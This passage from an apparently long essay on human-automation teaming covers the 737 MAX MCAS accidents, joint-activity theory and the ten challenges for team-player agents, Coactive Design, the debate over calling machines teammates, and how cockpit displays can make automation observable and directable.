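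Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the trim motor when a pilot pulls against the trim, for example after an autopilot fault. Boeing designed the system so that this switch was disabled while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop unwanted trim caused by an autopilot fault but not by MCAS, and the pilot might not know which was the cause.

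Boeing had not described MCAS by name in pilots' manuals or training. The first crew to crash did not know it existed.

### Three flights with false readings

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses flight recorder data to describe the two accidents and an earlier flight. On the earlier flight, a different crew safely landed the Lion Air aircraft that later crashed. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker warned of a stall throughout the flight. The crew corrected several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the stabiliser motor with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

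After landing, the captain told an engineer about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. But Indonesia's investigators, quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, found no record of the continuous stick shaker or the procedure the crew had used in the aircraft's log, so the next crew could not learn from it what had solved the problem.

That crew flew Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The stick shaker started during takeoff, and alerts about airspeed and altitude followed. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. The crew then retracted the flaps, a routine step that allowed MCAS to act. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, and MCAS stopped. According to Barshi and colleagues, the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. The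 crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the trouble, and they retracted them again.

Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting with the thumb switches but never mentioned the trim, even when he asked the first officer to take control. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

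Like the autopilot in Norman's fuel leak example, this captain compensated successfully without telling anyone. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of what he was doing while the stick shaker continuously rattled his hands. The first officer therefore lacked feedback from both his captain and MCAS.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, should therefore have known more than the Lion Air crew. Shortly after liftoff, the reading from their left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain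 only partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

The switches stopped MCAS, but they left the stabiliser out of trim and also disabled the pilots' thumb switches. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and David Woods wrote in 2024 that the aircraft was by then too fast for the pilots to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

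The Ethiopian crew seem to have identified the right switches, so at the end they lacked directability more than observability. They could not turn off MCAS without also losing their own powered trim.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reports that the Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS alone made the aircraft unrecoverable, while the NTSB also blamed the crew's response, their management of thrust and the airline's training. In formal comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB maintains that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

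The trim wheel is easier to turn at lower speeds, so reducing thrust early would have improved the crew's chances. The earlier Lion Air flight also shows that a crew could survive the fault. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the problem, but one success was weak evidence for this, because the next crew to fly the same aircraft with the same fault had just died.

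### Many warnings, but no explanation

These cockpits were silent in the sense that no signal indicated why the nose was going down. The pilots did get other information, since the column shook noisily, alerts appeared on the displays, and the trim wheel beside them turned.

| Signal | What a pilot could infer | What a pilot still had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker on the captain's side | The aircraft may be about to stall | Whether the warning was false |
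| Airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts | Instruments on one side are wrong | Which side, and what had caused both alerts |
| Turning trim wheel | Something is moving the stabiliser | Which system, and why |
| Heavy control column | The aircraft is out of trim | Whether the trim would move again |

The turning trim wheel was the most direct sign of MCAS, but the wheel also turns by itself in normal operation. On both the MAX and the previous 737, another automatic function, called speed trim, moves the stabiliser during manual flight. To recognise a fault, a pilot had to notice that the wheel was turning for too long or at the wrong time, while the stick shaker and alerts suggested other problems.

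Knowing that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have let the crews connect the signals. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to have an "AOA DISAGREE" message, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The FAA says the message appears when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The differences on the three flights were about 20 and 59 degrees, so a working message should have appeared on all of them. It would have pointed the crews to the sensors, but a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would still not have known what was moving the stabiliser.

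When several systems use the same bad data, each produces its own alert, and the crew have to work backwards to the common fault. On these flights, the misleading signals began before MCAS acted, and van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that the pilots were already busy diagnosing many problems by then.

Boeing's safety tests did not reproduce the alerts that competed for the crews' attention. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser movement that MCAS would command, but not the sensor fault that might cause it. The test pilots could therefore feel the column and see the trim wheel move without a stick shaker or disagreement alerts to distract them. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it immediately, and it rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

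FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had expected crews to deal with malfunctions within three seconds and had never tested repeated activations. Woods and Sarter's point that nobody can judge observability from the display alone applies here. A turning wheel that is obvious in a quiet test may be much less obvious to a pilot who believes the aircraft is about to stall.

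### A missing second sensor or a general risk?

The simplest explanation is that Boeing made an ordinary engineering mistake by having MCAS rely on a single sensor. Designers know that sensors fail, and critical systems usually compare several. The redesigned MCAS stops working for the rest of the flight if its two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. That comparison would probably have disabled MCAS on all three flights and prevented both crashes, without giving the pilots any new information.

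Dekker and Woods think this explanation is too narrow. They call MCAS a case of "wrong, strong and silent" automation, in which a system with high authority acts on a false picture of the world and people cannot see the mismatch in time to intervene. They borrow the idea of a literal-minded machine from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about machines that cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine can do harm even when it follows its rules perfectly. MCAS pushed the nose down, which would have been appropriate if the aircraft really had been close to a stall.

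Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signal going into MCAS. The signal indicated a very high angle of attack from the start of the flight, yet the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Someone who knew how aircraft fly would conclude that the sensor was broken. MCAS could not detect the fault because it checked only whether the reading was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

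Other incidents support Dekker and Woods' claim that the risk extends beyond single sensors. On Qantas Flight 72, according to van Paassen and colleagues, an electronic fault mislabeled some data. The resulting errors in the angle of attack were so brief that they could get past the system's validation checks, because the designers had not anticipated bad data in that form.

The missing comparison explains why these two aircraft crashed, and Boeing could correct it directly. Dekker and Woods explain why designers should expect some other false input to get through, and why supervisors need to see what the automation is acting on and have a workable way to stop it. They do not estimate how often that will happen, so a manufacturer cannot use their argument to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

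They also overstate MCAS's speed, writing that it moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with their trim switches. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times, which he could do because the switches interrupted MCAS. The danger came from the way MCAS kept reactivating and from what happened when someone else took over the controls.

### Did the automation fail?

MCAS did what its software told it to do, so some people said the automation had not failed. Dekker and Woods object that this counts only the software as "the automation" and leaves out the sensors, the alerts and the means of supervising it. Van Paassen and colleagues similarly argue that operators, such as pilots, care about what a system does for them, so they regard any erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation, whichever part caused it.

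These comments belong to a 2024 debate that began with Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that definitions of automation failure could be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond to it. They proposed separate categories for isolated faults, bad interactions among automated parts, breakdowns between people and automation, and human and organisational mistakes. MCAS fits several of these. An isolated sensor fault triggered it, its logic turned the fault into repeated commands, and the crews could not tell what was happening.

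Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worried about how people would use such labels after an accident. "Automation failure" directs investigators towards the technology, and "human performance challenges" towards the operators and their training. Neither label helps much in holding a company or regulator to account. The MAX crashes illustrate her concern, because neither label covers Boeing's untested assumptions about pilots or the guidance that allowed them.

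Randall Mumaw, who worked on the NASA analysis with Barshi, prefers to call such cases interface failures. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, he argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify what an interface conveys, including whether the automation's data are valid and how to intervene. His description fits Lion Air 610 well, since the crew lacked both kinds of information, but it fits the end of the Ethiopian flight less well, because a clearer display would not have given the pilots a way to stop MCAS and keep their electric trim.

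Skraaning and Jamieson had a different objection to Dekker and Woods's account, which they found vivid but hard to turn into experiments. The criticism is fair, because testing whether a new display makes automation less silent requires a measure of silence, such as how long a crew take to identify the system that is moving the stabiliser. But a concept can be useful to designers before researchers have measured it, and the MAX crashes show what can happen when nobody tests for the problem.

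### What changed before the MAX returned to service

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after grounding it. The main changes affected four things.

| Kind of change | What Boeing and the FAA changed |
|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. Mechanics must test the sensors before an aircraft returns to service. |
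| Authority | MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. A further limit ensures that pilots can always control the pitch with the column alone. The two flight control computers also check each other's trim commands. |
| Feedback | The "AOA DISAGREE" message works on every aircraft. A "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light comes on if MCAS shuts down because the sensors disagree. |
| Procedures and training | Boeing added or revised eight checklists. American airline pilots must complete special training before flying the MAX. |

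Most of the protection comes from the changes to sensors and authority. The FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, which abandons the assumption behind the original tests. Prioritising these changes over alerts is sensible because even an excellent alert takes time to understand, and a system with less authority gives the crew more time.

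The redesign did less to make MCAS observable. The FAA states that nothing has changed in the cockpit when MCAS operates normally, so pilots still get no message that it is moving the stabiliser. The new feedback mostly indicates that the system is unavailable or that its sensors disagree. The "AOA DISAGREE" message, which names the cause, also requires a larger sensor disagreement than the one that shuts MCAS down. If the sensors disagreed by 7 degrees, MCAS would shut down and the light would come on, but the message would not appear.

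MCAS can still rely on a single sensor, but only when the electronics detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The pilots learn of the failure from the warning light when they run a routine check during the descent. The FAA accepts this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could now cause only one limited movement. MCAS is therefore still fairly silent, but it can do much less harm.

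## What would automation have to do to be a team player?

The redesign of the 737 MAX made MCAS safer mainly by limiting what it could do. Other automated systems are useless without their authority, and for these Norman, Woods and Sarter took the human crew as their model. To follow that model, a designer needs to know what the members of a good crew do for one another and which of those things a machine can do.

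### Joint activity among people

Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied conversation, described it in *Using Language* (1996) as one kind of joint activity, in which people coordinate over an extended series of actions. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich, Woods and colleagues (2004) applied his account to relay races, road traffic and football teams, and then to automation. By their definition, people are engaged in a joint activity if they intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do, which excludes two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms.

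In one example, Bob wants to drive home after a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is driving somewhere near his home, so they agree that he will follow her car. Klein and colleagues call such an agreement a Basic Compact. It is an often unspoken commitment to work together, give up some immediate aims for the joint task, and repair misunderstandings. Alice therefore drives more slowly than she might and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. The compact also obliges anyone who wants to stop cooperating to tell the others.

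Suppose Alice changes her mind on the way and heads somewhere else without signalling. She has broken the compact, and Bob keeps following her although she is no longer leading him home. The convoy also needs mutual predictability, meaning that each driver can foresee roughly what the other will do. Bob's predictions are now wrong because he takes every turn to be part of the route. It needs mutual directability, meaning that each driver can change what the other is doing. If Bob flashes his headlights to ask Alice to slow down, she may no longer be watching for him. Finally, it needs common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the two share and keep up to date. Bob assumes they both still think of him as following her, but Alice no longer does.

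People can leave a joint activity this way without meaning harm. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. The autopilot in the Everglades crash had no intentions, but it affected the crew in much the same way when it stopped holding the altitude while they were relying on it.

Automation also needs to signal partial withdrawal. Drivers rushing someone to hospital may turn on their hazard lights to warn others that they will not be driving predictably. An autopilot that is still flying but close to its limit is in a similar position, but the autopilots in the China Airlines and Comair accidents had no equivalent of hazard lights.

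### When nobody asks

Klein and colleagues think that people working together inevitably lose some common ground, because they see different information and interpret it differently. They describe a common way for the loss to go unnoticed. One person wrongly believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't realize he should know it, so he never asks, and the first person takes his silence as confirmation that he knows.

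In a flight simulator study of how airline crews make decisions, researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing, based on a real event. The crew saw the fuel gauge falling but suspected it was faulty. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter and affect the handling, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

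When the crew watched the recording afterwards, the first officer explained his answer. The aircraft had been handling badly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he lost track of the discussion. He assumed the others already knew about the leak. He could cope, and he thought that was what the captain was asking.

This is close to Norman's thought experiment, in which a first officer flying by hand says he keeps having to correct more and more. The real first officer didn't say this, even when the captain asked. A person can report such things, as Norman said, but people do so only if they realise that somebody else needs the information. A display of how much correction the aircraft needed would have given the captain the answer, however the first officer understood the question.

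Pilots can lose common ground with a machine in the same way. In the A320 simulation by Sarter and Woods, pilots entered a series of altitude restrictions for their approach, and a controller then changed the runway. The restrictions still applied, but the software deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Klein and colleagues report that 4 of the 18 pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before breaking a restriction. A human colleague would probably have kept the restrictions, knowing that the runway change did not affect them.

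### Observability and directability from the start

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers have to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Their idea of observability included being able to see what the automation will do next. They thought many systems work adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines, even though investigators tend to blame those people when something goes wrong.

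The cockpit cases show why it is hard to add these properties later. A new display cannot show altitude restrictions that the software has already deleted. Even with a new alert, the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not have stopped MCAS and kept their powered trim, because the same switches turned off both.

A machine is hard to direct if people can only leave it alone or switch it off. Klein and colleagues quote Woods: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." Switching the machine off means losing its help in the middle of a problem. People also have a reason to put off stepping in, since even a small correction requires a complete takeover.

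Engineers often describe the middle ground between manual control and full automation with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978 while studying remotely operated underwater robots. At the lower levels, the computer suggests options to a person. Further up, it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that designers have relied too much on such levels, which do not show what the person and the computer need from each other. They point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough.

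Designers who follow the top of the scale also reduce feedback as they give the computer more authority, which is the pattern Norman complained about. At level 7, the computer acts and then has to inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Norman and Woods wanted feedback to increase with authority, which is possible because a machine that acts without permission can still report everything it does.

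A veto only lets a person accept or reject what the machine proposes. There are finer ways to redirect it:

- changing the target and letting the machine work out how to reach it
- setting a limit, such as a minimum altitude, and leaving the rest of the plan alone
- taking over one part of the task while the machine continues with the others
- pausing the machine, correcting one step and letting it resume.

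The crew who suddenly had to level off and turn left on their final approach needed only to change the target. The automation would not accept the change, so they had to switch everything off. Klein and colleagues are particularly interested in limits, which software researchers call policies. People can change a policy while the system is running, and separate software enforces it, so a faulty program cannot bypass it.

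### The ten challenges

Klein, Woods, Feltovich and two colleagues also published a short article in 2004 that turned the account of joint activity into ten challenges for designers. They wrote about "agents", meaning software or robots that can act on their own. The table groups the challenges by what a designer has to do to meet them.

| What the designer has to provide | Challenges |
|---|---|
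| A dependable commitment | The agent keeps to a Basic Compact, which includes giving notice when it is failing or can no longer take part (1) |
| Signals to people | It makes its status and intentions obvious (5) |
| Some grasp of what people are doing | It has an adequate model of the others' intentions and actions (2), and it interprets their signals (6) |
| Behaviour that people can foresee and change | It is predictable (3) and directable (4), it can negotiate about goals (7), and it treats plans as open to revision by everyone involved (8) |
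| Consideration for people's time and attention | It helps manage attention (9) and keeps down the cost of coordination (10) |

A designer has to balance the ten challenges, because meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator's habits meets the challenges about understanding people, but it may become less predictable. Operators may then be reluctant to change how they work, because they do not know what the machine will adapt to next.

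On status and intentions, the article argues that agents should make their targets, states, capacities, changes and upcoming actions obvious to the people who supervise them. It disagrees with the advice, sometimes given to developers, to build systems that people barely notice. We often predict what colleagues will do by imagining ourselves in their place, but this works badly with machines. The pilots, for example, wrongly expected the software to keep their altitude restrictions. People therefore need a mental model of the machine as a participant in the work, which is hard to form when the machine stays in the background.

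The advice about unnoticed systems suits equipment such as the yaw damper, but not automation that somebody has to supervise. Klein and colleagues add that agents sometimes fail to report that they have finished or abandoned a task. Users need this information even when everything has gone well, because they may be waiting to begin the next step.

Making information available does not ensure that anyone takes it in. Clark described a ladder in which a person has to attend to a signal, perceive what it contains, understand it and then act on it. People who act sensibly on a message have almost certainly read it, but it is risky to assume that they have read it just because somebody sent it. During an Army exercise that Klein and his colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he phoned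 to check.

Managing attention also means knowing when not to interrupt. Klein and colleagues cite research on accidents in which interruptions played a part, for example when air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist and the pilots then missed steps. A considerate colleague looks at what the other person is doing before speaking. The alarm thresholds discussed earlier do not depend on what the operator is doing, which is one reason for staged warnings. According to the article, it is harder for a machine to tell when a teammate is struggling but has not yet failed.

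All this communication takes time and effort. Klein and colleagues list several kinds of coordination cost, which the late runway change can illustrate. The crew have to reprogram the computer to give it the new information, and they lose time if one of them has to wait for the other to finish. Until the new plan is in place, the aircraft may keep flying in the wrong direction. If something then looks wrong, the crew also have to find out whether the problem came from the controller, the computer or their own entries.

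Coordination can take more time or effort than it saves. A 400-metre relay team usually has four runners. With 24, each runner would be fresher, but the team would lose too much time passing the baton. But cutting back on signals can simply postpone the burden. The A320 pilots did not have to read a message about the deleted restrictions, and most of them had trouble later in the descent as a result.

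*Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) shows how quickly the work of coordination builds up among people. When a software service failed, the responders proposed eight explanations and ruled out five of them in less than seven minutes. Within ten minutes they had also contacted a channel of 4,700 users, asked the support teams of three other services for help and organised a squad of ten. The responders would also have to keep informed any machine that joined the group, so it would have to save them more effort than it added.

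In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need for these skills grows as machines become more capable. They cite the US Department of Defense, whose investments in autonomous systems raised its operating costs instead of lowering them. They also distinguish the two meanings of "more intelligent" that Norman conflated, comparing many machines to a talented colleague nobody can work with.

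### Coactive Design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) offers a method for working out what a particular machine should display, which the ten challenges leave open. The method starts from what people and machines need from each other and groups the requirements under observability, predictability and directability.

The designer first breaks the task into subtasks and lists what each requires, such as sensing, interpreting or deciding. For each subtask, the designer judges whether the person or machine doing it can manage alone reliably, imperfectly, only in part or not at all. The designer then asks whether a teammate could help, and whether that help would be essential or just make the work faster or more reliable. Johnson et al. think the optional help, such as a warning or a remark that one is running late, is mostly what distinguishes great teams from good ones. Finally, the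 designer chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what each requires.

A small example is a robot that the roboticist Terrence Fong used in his 2001 thesis. It could drive around obstacles but could not always tell whether it needed to. For instance, it might mistake a clump of grass for a rock.

| Subtask | Can the robot do it alone? | How could a remote operator help? | What this requires |
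|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Yes | No help needed | Observability: the operator can see the obstacle too |
| Judge whether the robot can drive through | Not reliably | By making the judgement | Predictability: the robot always asks when it is unsure, before going on |
| Drive on or go around | Yes | By answering the question | Directability: the answer changes what the robot does |

Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed the operator a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the operator did not answer in time, the robot decided for itself. The operator therefore also has to know how long the robot will wait, a requirement that is not in the table. Otherwise, he may still be studying the picture after the robot has driven on.

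The same analysis applies to the autopilot in the fuel leak. It could keep the wings level without help, but only the crew could find out why this was taking more and more correction. They therefore needed to see the correction growing, to know that the autopilot would warn them before it reached its limit, and to be able to rebalance the fuel without first taking over the flying.

### A test in a robotics competition

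Johnson et al. used the method for their team's entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators had to get a simulated humanoid robot to cross rough ground, get into a car, drive it and get out, and attach a hose to a tap. DARPA delayed all communication by at least half a second and restricted the amount of data, partly to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for using more data and kept the operator closely involved. It came first of the 26 teams that qualified, with 52 points out of 60 to the runner-up's 39.

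The most useful evidence comes from how the team developed the hose task. They first recorded a successful attempt at picking up the hose and had the robot replay it as an automatic script. This failed often, because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then made the script run one step at a time and show each step in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but still had to abandon the script and write a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

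In the competition, the team ran 50 scripts over five attempts at the hose task, and only half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per attempt to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered every time by retrying or using another approach. The operator moved individual joints for only about 1 percent of arm commands, but three of the five attempts would have failed without that option.

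The overall score is weaker evidence for the method. The team was reporting on its own work and had no second entry, built another way, for comparison. It may have had better walking software or a better operator than its rivals, though its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. Johnson et al. acknowledge that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method. The hose task gives a better comparison because the same team changed the script in stages and saw what each change fixed, but this was ordinary development work, not a controlled experiment.

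The results may also not carry over to aircraft. A robot holding a hose can usually wait while its operator thinks, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. The operator was also fully occupied with the robot, and attempts lasted no more than 30 minutes. The competition therefore showed how valuable directability can be to someone already paying attention, but it did not test whether the same features would help a pilot who has watched an autopilot work properly for years.

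### The human in command

Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher at NASA, reached many of the same requirements from a different starting point. In his writing on human-centred automation in the 1990s, he argued that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, so they must be in command. To command effectively they must be involved, and to stay involved they must be informed. They must therefore be able to monitor the automation, which has to be predictable. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilots, and each to know what the other intends to do.

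Much of this matches the ten challenges, but Billings put more weight on involvement. A captain who only listens to regular reports from an autopilot is informed but may not be involved. Billings's principles are therefore closer to Norman's later view, that people should keep making the high-level decisions, than to the 1989 thought experiment.

The two accounts also differ over who may direct whom. In Coactive Design, direction can go both ways, and a machine that issues a warning is directing the person. Billings would have accepted the warning, but he gives the pilot final authority. This matters when the pilot and the automation conflict, for example when a pilot pulls back on the column and a protective system pushes the nose down. Billings's principles settle the conflict in favor of the pilot, who may be mistaken, whereas an account of good teamwork does not by itself settle which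 should prevail.

His demand that machines monitor people had limits. According to Klein and colleagues, Billings and Woods were both sceptical of machines that assess a person's state, such as fatigue or workload, and change their behaviour in response. Machines are so much worse than people at coordination that such a system could easily misjudge the person and add to the confusion.

### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

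Some researchers accept most of these requirements but object to calling a machine a teammate. William Clancey, a computer scientist, argued that machines work towards goals somebody has assigned them. He thought true collaboration needs a kind of consciousness that lets a participant have projects of its own, and he preferred the word "assistant". Clifford Nass had shown in many experiments that people respond socially to computers designed to seem human, yet he and Victoria Groom later concluded that "robots fail as teammates". They reasoned that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and they react badly when it can't.

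The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has made the broadest case against the word. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers cannot be legally or morally responsible for anything, so responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use them. He also quotes Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people may become attached to human-like robots and misuse them, expect them to take responsibility, or misjudge what they are suitable for. Shneiderman prefers the term "tele-bot" for a device that people control, even a highly automated one such as a Mars rover or a surgical robot.

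He thinks the teammate metaphor also leads to worse designs, because it encourages engineers to imitate people. One team had its rescue robot send operators written descriptions of the camera's view, when a photograph would have given them more detail more quickly. This is also a fair criticism of Norman, who took the first officer's spoken remark as his standard. A machine may have better ways than speech to show that its corrections are growing.

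Klein and colleagues replied to Clancey that few researchers would deny that people and machines differ. They wrote that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact, and that future ones might at best take part as a young child does. They kept the language of teamwork because it could help designers avoid surprises. That defence is reasonable, since most of the requirements do not depend on the teamwork metaphor. The surgeon using a tele-bot also has to see what it is doing, foresee what it will do and be able to redirect it. Fong's robot met all three requirements with a picture and a yes-or-no question, without anyone having to believe that it shared their goals.

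Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the choice between "tool" and "teammate" sterile and propose "sidekick" instead. But the word can still affect how much initiative people expect from a machine and whom they hold responsible for the result. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* and found that they disagreed about whether AI should take initiative or own outcomes.

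The Basic Compact is the hardest requirement to preserve without the team-player metaphor. A machine cannot promise to say when it is giving up, or be at fault for breaking a promise. Its manufacturer can make that commitment by specifying the conditions in which the machine will stop or become less effective, and the warning people will get beforehand. Regulators can then test whether the warning works and hold the manufacturer responsible if it does not.

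## How can a machine make its actions and intentions visible?

Woods and Sarter consider a display good if it helps people notice more than they were looking for. Designers can use that test to judge a finished display, but they need more specific guidance to create one, so Woods and Sarter set three requirements for cockpit automation. A display should show both the automation's current setting and changes in what it is doing. It should show what will happen next and when. And it should let pilots spot an abnormal pattern at a glance, without reading separate items and combining them.

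Mode labels do badly on all three. Suppose a Boeing 777 pilot wants to check whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. If the label for the automatic throttle shows "SPD", it is. If the label shows "HOLD" or "THR", the throttle system is engaged but is not controlling the speed. The pilot then has to read the pitch label too, because the autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose. The pilot has to remember which pitch modes do this and also check that the autopilot is on. From these checks, the pilot learns only whether the automation is controlling the airspeed now, not what it will do in the next minute.

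A designer could save much of that work by putting a coloured border around the airspeed reading whenever the automation is controlling it. Pilots look at the airspeed often, so they would have a good chance of seeing the border disappear. This goes further than making the labels brighter or larger, which Woods and Sarter thought would achieve little, but the border still shows only what the automation is doing now.

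The moving map meets all three requirements for horizontal flight. One line shows both what the crew have programmed and where the automation will fly the aircraft. If someone enters the wrong waypoint, the line bends in an odd direction, which a pilot can see without reading any coordinates.

A vertical equivalent is harder to design. Woods and Sarter call vertical navigation "inherently a four dimensional problem". An airliner can nearly always follow a gentle turn on the map, whatever its speed, but in a descent, height, distance, speed and time all affect one another. Lowering the nose steepens the descent but also speeds up the aircraft, which may reach a speed limit before it has lost enough height. A side view of the planned descent can therefore show a path that the aircraft cannot follow in the actual wind.

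### Seven things to show during a descent

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw gives a fuller list of what a crew should understand about the automation: its state, its current targets, its limits in reaching them, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its actions are reasonable in the wider situation, and how to intervene.

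In the earlier example of an unexpected tailwind, an aircraft flying at its speed limit covers 5.5 miles a minute and gets another 150 feet above its planned path every minute. After the first minute, the automation stops following the path. Suppose the aircraft reaches the limit 25.5 miles before a waypoint that a controller wants it to cross at 10,000 feet. The table shows what the crew would need to see at three moments.

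| Item | 36 miles out | 25.5 miles out | 20 miles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Following the path | Following the path at the speed limit | Holding speed, no longer following the path |
| Target | 10,000 feet at the waypoint | 10,000 feet at the waypoint | The speed limit only |
| Limits in reaching the target | Speed has 10 knots left to rise | Cannot descend fast enough without more drag | Will cross the waypoint about 700 feet too high |
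| Approach to a boundary | Will leave the path in about 3 minutes | Will leave the path in 1 minute | Has left the path, with the waypoint less than 4 minutes away |
| Data validity | Tailwind is 30 knots stronger than the plan assumes | Same | Same |
| Reasonableness | The plan fits the controller's instruction but not the wind | Continuing unchanged will break the instruction | The automation is no longer trying to meet the instruction |
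| How to intervene | Use the speedbrakes to stop the speed rising | Use the speedbrakes to descend 150 feet a minute faster | Descend about 190 feet a minute faster, or tell the controller |

The first two columns give the crew more time to act. To meet the restriction, they have to descend 150 feet a minute faster to match the path, and faster still to lose the height they are already above it. If they act 20 miles out, they are 150 feet too high with 20 ÷ 5.5 = 3.6 minutes left, so they need to descend 150 + 150 ÷ 3.6, or about 190, feet a minute faster. If they notice only at 10 miles, they are about 420 feet too high with 1.8 minutes left and need about 380 feet a minute more. At 5 miles, they need about 765.

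Seven lines of text would convey all this but would not meet the requirement to be readable at a glance. Most of the table can be drawn instead. A side view could show the planned and predicted paths as two lines, with a marker at the waypoint for the required altitude. The widening gap between the lines would show the target, the limit and the coming miss together. The display would then need words only for the mode, the wind and the suggested action.

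The prediction may be wrong because, at 36 miles, the automation can measure the wind only at the aircraft's present altitude. If the tailwind weakens lower down, the crew may have used the speedbrakes unnecessarily, because the aircraft would have rejoined its path without them. A designer could draw the predicted path as a band that narrows as the waypoint gets closer, so that the crew can see how uncertain the prediction is.

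### Signals that do not need central vision

A pilot who is looking elsewhere will miss even an excellent visual display. People can read only what is near the centre of their vision, one item at a time. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, argues that cockpit designers rely increasingly on central vision, although people have other channels. Peripheral vision is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness, and touch works wherever a person is looking.

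In *Good vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested touch as a signal for mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the participants were 21 flight instructors who averaged more than 600 flying hours. A third had only the usual visual labels, a third only a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third both. They flew a desktop simulator of a computerised airliner and had to report mode changes and other events, such as nearby traffic.

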